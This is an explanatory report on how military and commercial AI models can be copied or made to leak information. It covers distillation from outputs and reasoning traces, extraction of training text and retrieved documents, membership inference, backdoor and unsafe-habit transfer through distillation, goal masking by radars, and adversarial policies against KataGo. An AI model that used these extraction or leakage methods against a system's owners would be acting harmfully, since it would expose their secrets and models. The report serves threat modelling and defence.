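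Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two commercial language models by querying them. This layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens but the internal list is much shorter, so the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has numbers. The researchers used this limit to find the length of the list and then the layer itself, up to a transformation that cannot be determined from the model's answers. The queries needed to recover the layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, both older OpenAI models. The researchers estimated that recovering it would cost $2,000 to $8,000 for two versions of GPT-3.5, but they did not do so.

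OpenAI confirmed the sizes that Carlini and colleagues had found, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. The result was surprising because it showed that an outsider could recover any weights at all. But the researchers saw no obvious way to recover weights beyond the last layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer. A rival that had only the last layer of a targeting model could not run the model or build anything with it.

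### Accuracy and fidelity

A copier that can't have the original must decide in what respect its copy should resemble it. Jagielski and colleagues separate two goals. Let *f* be the original, *g* the copy, *x* a query and *y* the correct answer. Over some collection of queries:

accuracy = Pr[*g*(*x*) = *y*]

fidelity = Pr[*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)]

Accuracy is the share of queries that the copy gets right. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, including the original's mistakes. Suppose the original and the copy each identify 90 out of 100 vehicles correctly, but their mistakes fall on different vehicles. They are equally accurate, but they disagree on 20 vehicles, so fidelity is 80 percent.

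An adversary that wants to build a weapon needs an accurate model and gains nothing from reproducing the original's mistakes. If it wants to defeat the original instead, it needs fidelity, because it is looking for those mistakes. The invented threat statement was about building a recognition model, so counting correct identifications was the right test.

The choice of queries matters because a copy can agree with the original on ordinary pictures but disagree on unusual ones. Jagielski and colleagues had one network label a set of clothing pictures, then repeatedly trained copies on those labels. Even with identical data, random differences in training limited agreement to about 93.4 percent on ordinary test pictures. On pictures altered to fool the original, agreement fell to 67 percent. A copy made by training is therefore less reliable for working out how to fool the original than its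 score on ordinary pictures suggests.

### How distillation works

In distillation, the copier adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the student's answers are from the teacher's. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, use a standard form of the loss for a teacher that returns full probabilities:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(*g*(*x*), *y*) + α · *T*<sup>2</sup> · KL(*f*<sub>*T*</sub>(*x*) ‖ *g*<sub>*T*</sub>(*x*))

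The first term, the cross-entropy, penalises the student for giving a low probability to the correct answer. A copier that doesn't know the correct answers sets α to 1, which removes this term. The second term compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln(*p*<sub>*i*</sub> / *q*<sub>*i*</sub>). The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

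Suppose the teacher assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for tank, 0.25 for armoured carrier and 0.05 for truck, while the student assigns 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Both would label it "tank", so a copier who saw only labels would find nothing to correct. The divergence is 0.23, and reducing it teaches the student that the vehicle looks much more like a carrier than a truck. Raising the temperature *T* gives the less likely categories more weight. At *T* = 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The factor *T*<sup>2</sup> keeps the term's influence on training roughly constant as *T* changes.

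Most chatbots return only text. The copier then treats the teacher's text as the correct answer and trains the student to predict it one token at a time:

loss = − Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ln *g*(*y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*</sub>)

If the teacher's next word is "fuel" and the student gave it a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it would add 0.11. The loss uses only the word the teacher produced, so the student doesn't learn which other words were almost as likely.

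This loss also explains why a student learns more from a reasoning trace than from a final answer. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes a school maths problem about an aircraft with 12 rows of eight seats, of which passengers may use only three-quarters. The final answer, 24 empty seats, gives the student a single number to predict, and many wrong rules could produce it. A trace also includes the intermediate results, 96 seats in total and 72 in use, so the student can learn each step. Real traces are much longer. In tests reported in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), traces from DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model, averaged about 6,100 tokens.

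### What each kind of output gives away

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) counts reasoning traces, token probabilities and detailed answers among the rich outputs that put a developer's investment at risk. The table also includes the plainer outputs that military systems often produce.

| Output | What one answer contains | Where an adversary might see it | What the copier still lacks |
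|---|---|---|---|
| Label | One category | Beside a box on intercepted drone video | How close the other categories came |
| Scores | A number for every category, or for the top few | A supplier's test interface | Categories the owner left out |
| Text | One answer of the many the model could have given | A leaked intelligence summary | The alternatives, and often the query |
| Token probabilities | The likelihood of each possible next token | A developer interface to a shared base model | Most of the weights |
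| Reasoning trace | The steps before the answer, in words | A public chatbot that displays its working | Steps the model did not write out |

Two of these rows are more serious for an armed force than they look. Intercepted drone video with the model's labels on it pairs each image with the model's answer, so an adversary gets finished training examples without sending a query. And a staff that wants to check a model's recommendations has good reason to save its reasoning traces. If those traces are attached to the report, anyone who receives a leaked copy also gets the most useful output for training a student model.

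### Copying a recogniser without its training pictures

An adversary rarely has the pictures the owner used to train a recognition model. Cheng and colleagues write that the adversary can instead send the model pictures from its own collection, or use a second model to generate artificial queries. A military rival would probably start with its own collection, since it has cameras, vehicles and footage from exercises.

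The largest test by Jagielski and colleagues took this route. The teacher was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures that outsiders could not obtain. The copiers had 1.3 million pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of everyday objects in 1,000 categories, and used the teacher to label some or all of them. For comparison, the experimenters trained the same type of network on the pictures' existing human labels. This design matches the two-team test in the invented threat statement, so the result shows how much the teacher's outputs added.

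The teacher's outputs improved the copy only slightly. When the copiers used a tenth of the pictures, the outputs raised accuracy from 83.5 to 84.8 percent, counting a picture as correct if the right category was among the network's first five guesses. With all the pictures, accuracy rose from 93.7 to 94.3 percent, compared with 97.2 percent for the teacher. Showing the copiers only the five highest scores did not noticeably weaken the copy.

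But ImageNet comes with labels, and photographs of armoured vehicles under netting mostly don't. Without public labels, the second team would start at a lower accuracy, and the teacher's answers could add much more. How much more depends on how many labels a copier needs. In a separate experiment on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on a few of the teacher's answers and many unlabelled pictures. With 250 queries the copy reached 88.0 percent accuracy, and with 4,000 it reached 93.3 percent, close to the teacher's 95.8. Without the unlabelled pictures, the copies reached 53.4 and 86.5 percent. The unlabelled pictures were the teacher's own training set, which a real rival would not have, so the higher figures overstate how well a rival's copy would do.

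They also weaken the case that outputs are valuable. If 4,000 labels are enough, a person who knows armoured vehicles could write them in about 67 hours at one a minute, so the teacher's answers save a rival two weeks of an expert's time. The answers help much more when even experts can't identify the vehicle, for instance in thermal images of one under a net, or when the task needs hundreds of thousands of labels. The 500,000 queries are therefore unlikely to be the main constraint for the company in the invented statement. It needs suitable photographs, and the public product must already be good at this task.

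Most military recognition models are detectors, which find objects in a scene and draw a box around each one. They are harder to copy than classifiers that name a single object. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that attackers can reconstruct object detectors and path-planning models for autonomous driving from their outputs alone, so it is reasonable to assume that a military detector can be copied in principle. Neither this finding nor the experiments with digits, clothing and everyday objects show how many queries the copy would take or how well it would work from 3,000 metres in haze. An armed force that had tested its own detectors would have little reason to publish the results, so an army that needs these answers has to run the test itself.

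### How much ability reaches a language-model student

Training on a language model's visible reasoning can improve another model far more than training on its final answers alone. Allouah and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the outputs of three commercial models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Llama initially scored 0.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3.4 percent, while training on visible reasoning raised it to between 51.8 and 54.8 percent, depending on the commercial model.

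For school mathematics, the commercial outputs seem to have added nothing to what the student could have learned from a free model. In another run, the same student reached 58.0 percent after training on traces from a seven-billion-weight DeepSeek model that anyone can download. That was well below the teacher's own 87.2 percent, but better than any student of the commercial models. Allouah and colleagues did not, however, design the two runs as a comparison.

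On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the student scored 11.3 percent after training on final answers and between 12.1 and 16.3 percent after training on visible reasoning. Good reasoning traces can't give a small student an ability it is too small to hold. This matters for weapons because a model that runs on a drone must be small, while one that helps a planning staff can be large enough to need a data centre.

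Commercial developers now usually hide the full reasoning trace and show a summary, but Zhang and colleagues found that this protects the model only partly. They trained another model to write plausible reasoning that fitted the visible answers and summaries, then trained student models on the result. A student with eight billion weights scored 52.4 percent on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 16.4 percent when trained directly on the summaries and answers.

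The gap probably overstates the gain, because training on bare answers can do harm. A different student in the same study fell from 71.2 to 61.0 percent after such training. A comparison with students trained on a weak open-weight model's own traces is a better measure. On a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, those students scored 19.7 percent, and students that also drew on the commercial model scored 31.6 percent. The commercial outputs thus added about 12 percentage points, even though the developer had hidden the reasoning.

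How widely an ability shows in the teacher's answers also affects whether a student picks it up. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave teachers two hidden properties and checked which ones reached the students. One was knowledge of a science test, gained by training on its questions. The other was a backdoor that made the teacher refuse to answer only when a prompt contained a trigger. The students then trained on the teachers' responses to ordinary prompts unrelated to either property.

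| Hidden property | Teachers | Students before | Students trained on text | Students trained on full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the science test | 56.6% and 64.7% | 26.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Refusal when the trigger appears | 99% and 100% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

The student figures are averages over four models. The students gained some science knowledge by either route, but closed only about a seventh of the gap with their teachers. A control makes this result more convincing, because one student gained nothing on the science test from an ordinary teacher that had not seen the questions. The students also improved slightly after training only on strings of numbers from the teachers. That result is weaker, because most of the gain also appeared with the ordinary teacher in the control.

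Student models acquired the backdoor almost only when they trained on the teacher's full probabilities. If the trigger never comes up, the teacher's text shows little sign of the backdoor, but its probabilities still contain traces of it. Suppose an army tunes a model to respond unusually to one rare situation, such as the appearance of a particular allied vehicle on a particular front. A rival that trains a copy on the model's text and never asks about that situation is unlikely to acquire the behaviour. The rival could acquire some of the behaviour from an interface that returns probabilities, so the threat model should list that kind of interface separately.

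Broad habits pass through a model's outputs even if the copier doesn't want them. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) measured this in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Student models whose teacher had a habit of deleting things did the same in 35.5 percent of cases, against 1.2 percent for a baseline. Results ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent between training runs, but the effect persisted in larger models. A weapons bureau that distils somebody else's model may therefore inherit faults it doesn't know about, and checking for them uses some of the time saved by copying.

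### What a substitute model is good for

A substitute model can be useful to an adversary even if nobody would put it in a weapon, because the adversary can search it for weaknesses offline. An enemy unit that wants to hide its tanks could try 10,000 camouflage patterns on the substitute, then paint the best one on a single tank and watch how the army's drone responds, so the army would see only one unusual-looking tank.

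Copying a model first can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Tramèr and colleagues studied an attack that reconstructs recognisable faces from a face-recognition model for 40 people. Attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. Copying the model first took about 41,000, and the rest of the work happened offline. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) also treats extraction as a starting point for other attacks, including recovering training data and designing inputs that cause errors.

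An adversary can design such inputs on a copy because errors often carry over from one model to another, especially when the models are similar. When Jagielski and colleagues altered pictures to fool their copies of neural networks, every picture that fooled the copy also fooled the original. An adversary is unlikely to match that rate against a military detector, because those networks were tiny and the copies almost perfect. But a lower rate may be enough. If one camouflage pattern in five carries over, an adversary that can test a few in the field is likely to find one that works.

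Some adversaries can get a substitute without extracting anything. If the army built its recogniser from an open-weight model, the rival can download the same model and study it. The army's tuning will have changed some of that model's weaknesses but not others. The access entry in a threat statement should therefore record which public model, if any, the military one came from.

When the owner retrains its model, a substitute predicts the new version's mistakes less accurately, so an adversary that wants to deceive the model has to start collecting answers again. Retraining does not affect a rival that wanted the ability for its own weapons, because its copy still recognises tanks as well as it did before.

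## Third step: establish what else outputs and behaviour reveal

An adversary that cannot train a student model may still learn something useful from outputs. A language model can reproduce text from its training data or from documents it was given only for reference, and a machine's movements can reveal its objective. In each case the adversary gains information rather than a copy of an ability, so the owner needs a separate threat statement with its own test.

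### Training text that a model can repeat

Language models learn some passages of their training text so well that they can reproduce them word for word. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the weights hold a passage in some form, from extraction, where the model produces that passage in an answer. A model may have memorised many passages that nobody has found a way to extract.

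Short matches prove little, because any fluent model will sometimes write five ordinary words in the same order as a book. Researchers usually count only matches of at least 50 tokens (roughly 37 words). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose this length after comparing recent news articles with older training data. Apart from quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

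Researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT for $200, and estimated that more queries could yield over ten times as much. Under earlier attacks, ChatGPT had looked about 50 times more private than any previous model because its training as a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The method did not work on any other commercial model they tested. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

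Newer models still repeat training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts in August and September 2025 to recover the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial models. The researchers obtained 95.8 percent of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They didn't have to bypass safeguards in the Gemini and Grok models. They mostly picked books that an open-weight model was known to have memorised, yet most of their attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less.

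Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, which gives adversaries another way to extract information from it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 81 books. Before fine-tuning, it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on one novelist's work, models reproduced passages by more than 30 other authors, the longest over 460 words.

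Liu and colleagues also state that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper disputes this figure because it counts any match of five or more words, pools matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and may include wording that the prompts gave away. The breakdown in Liu's paper supports this objection. For test books by other authors, 76.6 percent of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. But Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine, and runs of 50 or more words covered 68.9 percent of the children's novel *Coraline*.

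For a weapons programme, the valuable text would be a test report, an analysis of why a seeker failed, or a table of how vehicles look in infrared. A model is much less likely to have memorised such a document than a famous novel, which appears many times in web data. The researchers also had the books when they wrote their prompts, whereas a rival wouldn't have the opening lines of a secret report.

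The rival would also struggle to tell a real passage from an invented one. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an open model, given the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, would complete the next ten tokens exactly. The model did so for 7.54 percent of passages from its training data and 1.84 percent of comparable passages that it could not have seen, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. The researchers could measure this because the training data was public. An engineer who extracts a missile's supposed turning radius has no such check, and a wrong figure could delay the programme by months.

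### Whether a record was in the training data

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest known membership inference attacks on models with up to a billion weights, and trained more than 4,000 other models to calibrate it. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack scores a record from the training data higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and under ordinary training conditions the attack stayed below 0.7. Training a model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

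Fine-tuned models are more exposed, because developers often run through a small set of documents several times. The adversary can also compare the tuned model with the public model it came from. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at places in a record where the tuned model's best guess for the next token is wrong. At each one, they measure how much tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token:

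δ = ln *p*<sub>tuned</sub> − ln *p*<sub>base</sub>

The score is the sum of the rises divided by the sum of the falls. If the rises add up to 1.6 and the falls to 0.4, the score is 4. A high score suggests the record was in the tuning data, because training on a record raises the probability of its tokens even where the model's top prediction is still wrong.

With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of articles not used for tuning, the attack identified 82.6 percent of the news articles used to tune GPT-2, a small older model. It identified only 1.5 percent when the developers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. For the larger Llama-2, the figures were 99.0 and 17.6 percent. An army that tunes a model on sensitive documents can therefore reduce this leak considerably by using LoRA. It can also withhold token probabilities, which the attack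 needs.

Even an attack that detects 82.6 percent of training documents would often mislead an adversary. If the adversary held 10,000 documents and the army had trained on 100 of them, the attack would correctly flag about 83 and wrongly flag about 99, so just over half of its hits would be false.

The gain for a weapons programme is small in any case. If a rival learns that the army trained its model on a stolen manual for the rival's new armoured vehicle, the rival may change the vehicle's appearance or tactics.

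### Documents and secrets that a model reads while answering

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation instead of relying on what the model memorised. Software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil does this with files that users upload. These passages are complete and current, which makes them a better target than training text the model has only partly memorised.

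*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks on such systems, giving each attack 200 queries. It scored each attack by how many different passages it recovered, as a share of the most it could have recovered if every query had brought up entirely new ones. On a collection of company emails, one attack scored 88.3 percent against a system built on Gemini 3 Flash and 6.8 percent against one built on DeepSeek-V3. A different attack scored 64.4 percent against the DeepSeek system, so an owner who tests a system with a single attack may badly underestimate the leak. Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more.

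The lack of an API would slow down distillation from GenAI.mil, but it offers no real protection against an intruder extracting documents from the store the model searches, because the intruder could type 200 queries in an afternoon. If the store holds designs or test results, this may be the most useful leak for a weapons programme. But the intruder needs an account, and if that account can already open the documents, the intruder doesn't need the model. The model adds to the danger only where it retrieves files that the user has no permission to read.

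The store's contents matter as much. The Navy prohibits personal and health information on GenAI.mil, but Oliverio reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Such an order would teach a rival how an American corps plans, but not how to make a weapon. A system can leak its old answers as well as its source documents. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of privacy in retrieval systems, warns that systems that store sensitive answers may repeat them in response to later queries.

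A model can also leak a secret while refusing to reveal it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, told eight commercial models to protect a number and then sent them ordinary requests on other subjects. The models tended to avoid the number, which left statistical traces in harmless answers. A decoder trained to read those traces recovered 82 percent of four-digit secrets exactly from Claude Opus 4.6, the leakiest model at that length. For two of the eight models, the decoder did no better than chance at four digits. More elaborate instructions to keep the secret raised the share of digits recovered from Claude Opus 4.6 from 5 to 64 percent.

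If the systems share a base model, the adversary can train its decoder on the public version in advance. It still has to know how long the secret is and obtain several answers from the system that holds it. The experiment recovered four-digit numbers, such as might identify a radio frequency. These could help an enemy find or listen to a unit, but they would not help it build AI weapons.

### Harmless answers that add up

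An adversary may be able to infer sensitive information from answers that are harmless individually. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes an adversary that questions several AI agents one after another, each with its own harmless data. The adversary combines their answers with what it already knew to work out a sensitive fact that is in none of their databases.

In an invented example, a model gives three answers about a drone project. The first names the thermal camera the project bought, the second gives the altitudes at which it booked a test range, and the third shows that it moved six image-recognition engineers onto urgent work after the trial. A rival's engineers could infer which sensor the drone uses, how high it flies when it looks for targets, and that recognition probably fails at that height. They might then choose a different camera or fly lower, which would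 help them avoid a failed trial of their own.

Filters that inspect each answer separately would let all three through. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) makes this argument about safety filters in general and compares them with older privacy methods that failed because they ignored how pieces of data combine. Armed forces knew about this problem long before language models existed. Xavier Lugo, who then led the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, said at an event that unclassified data could already add up to something classified, and that language models made this faster (DefenseScoop, 2024). He also doubted that anyone could trust a model's output to be real, which is a problem for the adversary too.

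The Pentagon has since begun a pilot that uses AI in the classification process, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the software checks documents one at a time, it will have the same weakness as the filters. Comparing documents could let it flag combinations to officials that no human reviewer would notice, but it would need access to all of them.

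### The plan to train on classified data

These leaks would matter more if the weights contained secrets. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. Models already processed such data on classified networks without being trained on it. The new versions would learn from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

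The official behind the report described several safeguards. Training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. Before training on classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models learned from unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

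These safeguards protect the data during training, but the main objection is about what the trained model could reveal. myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο* reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center in Washington, that a model could reveal an agent's name to military users who lack the clearance to know it. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* considers a leak to the internet or to the AI companies unlikely because the systems are offline. That is reasonable for accidental leaks, but it doesn't cover an insider who questions the model for a foreign intelligence service.

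Retrieval would avoid part of the problem. Software can check a user's clearance before it opens a document, and an administrator can delete a document from the store. Neither is possible for a fact spread across billions of weights. Brian Raymond, whose company Unstructured prepares data for such systems, recommends retrieval in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*. The same article quotes Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies on the "Catch-22" that too much data creates a security threat and too little makes the tool less useful. Suppliers have an interest in the outcome, and one of them estimated the market for secure AI infrastructure at about $2 billion in an interview with Fortune (2026).

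Retrieval is the better default for names, places and dates, which users look up one at a time. Training is easier to justify for skills that aren't written down in any document, such as recognising a missile launcher in a poor radar image. A team that trains on secrets has good reason to avoid repeated passes over a small set of documents, because repetition increases memorisation.

Since March, the Pentagon has moved ahead with running models on classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes agreements it signed with major technology companies in May, and an official there spoke of adding models at every classification level. Under Secretary Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. These accounts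 are about deployment and don't establish whether any company has begun to train on classified data. A threat model should treat such training as a possible change to the asset entry and record who would be told if it began.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

An enemy pilot has no account on an air-defence network but can still learn from it. Some radars adapt to their targets by changing their signals or dividing their tracking time among several aircraft. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley, Evans and Moran, 2020) describes how a target can vary its movements, record how the radar responds, and test whether those responses fit a consistent goal. Because the pilot chooses the movements, the pilot knows the radar's inputs as well as its outputs, unlike an observer counting air strikes.

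The test comes from economics, where Sydney Afriat worked out in 1967 how to tell whether a shopper's purchases are consistent with stable preferences. In the radar version, the purchases are the radar's choices, such as how much attention it gives to each of two aircraft. The aircraft's movements act as prices because they change what the radar must give up to watch one aircraft more closely.

Let *p*<sub>*t*</sub> be the prices at observation *t*, *x*<sub>*t*</sub> the choice, and *p*<sub>*t*</sub> · *x*<sub>*t*</sub> its total cost. Afriat showed that the choices fit some goal for which more is better exactly when there are numbers *u*<sub>*t*</sub>, and positive numbers λ<sub>*t*</sub>, such that for every pair of observations *s* and *t*:

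*u*<sub>*s*</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>*t*</sub> + λ<sub>*t*</sub> *p*<sub>*t*</sub> · (*x*<sub>*s*</sub> − *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *u*<sub>*t*</sub> is the value of the choice to the radar, and λ<sub>*t*</sub> is the rate at which a slightly larger budget would have raised that value. Two observations are enough to show how the test works.

| Case | Prices | Choice | Cost of that choice | Cost of the other choice |
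|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 5 | 7 |
| Consistent | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 5 | 7 |
| Swapped | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | 7 | 5 |
| Swapped | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 | 5 |

In the consistent case, the option the radar didn't choose always exceeded its resource limit, so its choices don't conflict. Setting both *u* values to 0 and both λ values to 1 satisfies the inequalities. In the swapped case, the radar first chose (1, 3), which used 7 units, when (3, 1) would have used only 5, so it must prefer (1, 3). Its second choice implies the opposite preference. The two inequalities add up to 0 ≤ −2(λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>), which is impossible when both λ values are positive, so no consistent goal explains these choices.

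A radar that passes the test becomes more predictable. Suppose the pilot next creates prices of (1, 1) and the radar has a budget of 4. Without the earlier observations, the pilot could expect any choice from (4, 0) to (0, 4). But at the first observation, the radar spent 5 on (3, 1) when (4, 0) would have cost only 4, which shows that it prefers (3, 1). Both now cost 4, so choosing (4, 0) would contradict that preference. The same reasoning applies at the other end, so the two observations halve the range of possible choices, leaving only those from (3, 1) to (1, 3).

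Real observations contain errors, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues developed a statistical version of the test and a way for the target to choose manoeuvres that reveal more about the radar. Passing the test doesn't identify a single goal, because many goals usually fit the same choices. With few observations, a radar that has no goal may pass by luck.

This knowledge mostly helps an adversary defeat the radar. An adversary who knows that the radar neglects slow aircraft whenever a fast one turns sharply can send a fast decoy. An engineer building a similar radar learns which trade-off the other side considered sensible. That is a useful hint, but it leaves out the antenna, the signal processing and the software that makes the choice.

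### Hiding the goal

Because the inference depends on consistent choices, the radar can spoil it by deliberately making some bad ones. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Meta-Cognition*, designed a radar that departs slightly from its best settings so that an observer testing its behaviour wrongly concludes that it isn't pursuing a goal. In their simulations, small departures confused the observer a good deal.

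The two-observation case shows how much performance a radar can lose by disguising its goal. One goal that fits the consistent choices is to make the smaller of *x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> and 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> as large as possible. By that measure, (3, 1) and (1, 3) are each worth 5. Suppose the radar instead chooses (1, 2) at the first observation and (2, 1) at the second. Each choice uses the full budget of 5, but the other would have used only 4, so the test finds a contradiction. The disguise lowers the value of each choice from 5 to 4, or by 20%. With more observations, smaller departures from the best choices may be enough to hide the goal.

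A fifth might be acceptable on a peacetime patrol and disastrous during a missile attack. Masking therefore suits routine operations, when the enemy is collecting observations and little depends on any one response.

Observed behaviour is weaker evidence than a stolen file because the side under observation can stage it. Before D-Day, for example, the Allies displayed inflatable tanks in England to suggest a landing at Calais. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* uses this deception to explain why pattern recognition is easy to fool.

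### The Go program that lost to weak players

A fixed opponent is easier to study than one that changes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to play against a frozen version of KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. The trained programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They lured it into positions where it failed to recognise that a large ring-shaped group of its stones was in danger. Human players learned the trick and used it without a computer, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

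The winning programs had learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well, so somebody who wanted a strong Go program would have gained almost nothing from them. This is good evidence that a threat model should treat the defeat of a system and the proliferation of its capabilities as separate risks.

The weakness has been difficult to repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The attackers won 91 percent of games against a version trained on examples of the weakness, 81 percent against one trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78 percent against one with a different type of network.

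The Go researchers could play as many games as they liked and query KataGo's network during training. An enemy facing a real air-defence system can't arrange millions of engagements, and it may lose an aircraft in each one. The result applies more directly to an adversary that has a good substitute model or has captured the system.

### Wartime reserve modes

Armed forces used wartime reserve modes against observant enemies long before they had trained models. These modes are settings of a radar, radio, weapon or jammer that its owner keeps unused in peacetime. The enemy can't record a signal that nobody has transmitted, so it can't prepare a countermeasure for it.

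An early example of the same idea is Britain's handling of "Window", metal strips dropped from aircraft to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. The British had it ready in 1942 but held it back until the raid on Hamburg in July 1943, partly for fear that Germany would copy it and use it against British cities. Germany had invented the same thing, called Düppel, and was keeping it secret for the same reason. Secrecy preserved the surprise, but Germany already knew how to make the strips, so it would have learned little about making them from seeing Window used a year earlier.

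An army could treat a model in the same way by training a second recogniser on different data and keeping it off its drones until a war begins. Camouflage tuned against the peacetime model would then work less reliably. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) makes a related proposal to use several different models for each task and rebuild them regularly, so that an enemy who obtains one system can't rely on what it learns. Operators of a reserve model would first encounter its mistakes in combat, so the army needs to exercise it beforehand somewhere the enemy can't watch.

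### Captured devices

All these protections weaken when an enemy captures the machine. In December 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone largely intact, and in 2014 it displayed what it called a copy. After Israel shot down an Iranian drone in February 2018, Israeli officers said its design was based on the RQ-170. A captured device can therefore help an enemy build a new weapon, although the clearest similarity in this case is in the airframe, and the work took years.

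Newer drones carry their models onboard. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian strike drone that uses AI to find targets. Its computer was a Chinese-made board with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a commercial product that Ukraine could buy as well. A captor can learn from such a parts list which hardware is good enough for the job, but the list doesn't show whether anyone recovered a working model from the drone.

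If the captor can read the weights, it has a recogniser that already runs on a drone's small computer, which is closer to a weapon component than any leaked text or collection of answers. But a model from an enemy drone has mostly learned to find the captor's own vehicles, so the captor must usually retrain it on pictures of enemy vehicles before using it to strike them. The model is more useful where both armies use the same equipment, as Russia and Ukraine do with many Soviet-designed tanks.

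The two-team test can measure this too, if one team starts from the captured weights and the other from an open-weight detector. Tamper protection may delay the captor, but the captor can work on the device for months. An army that loses drones every week should assume an unlimited query budget in this threat statement.

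## The record: who has used whose outputs, and for what

There is good public evidence that Chinese AI companies have trained models on the outputs of American models. The evidence that Chinese military researchers have done the same is thinner and comes mostly from their own papers. Nobody has published evidence of a drone or missile that finds its targets with a model trained on the outputs of another country's models. Nearly everyone who has reported on the subject has a stake in the dispute, so it matters who makes each claim and what they could observe.

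### What the model companies saw in their logs

The most detailed first-hand account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). The company reported that three Chinese developers held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers.

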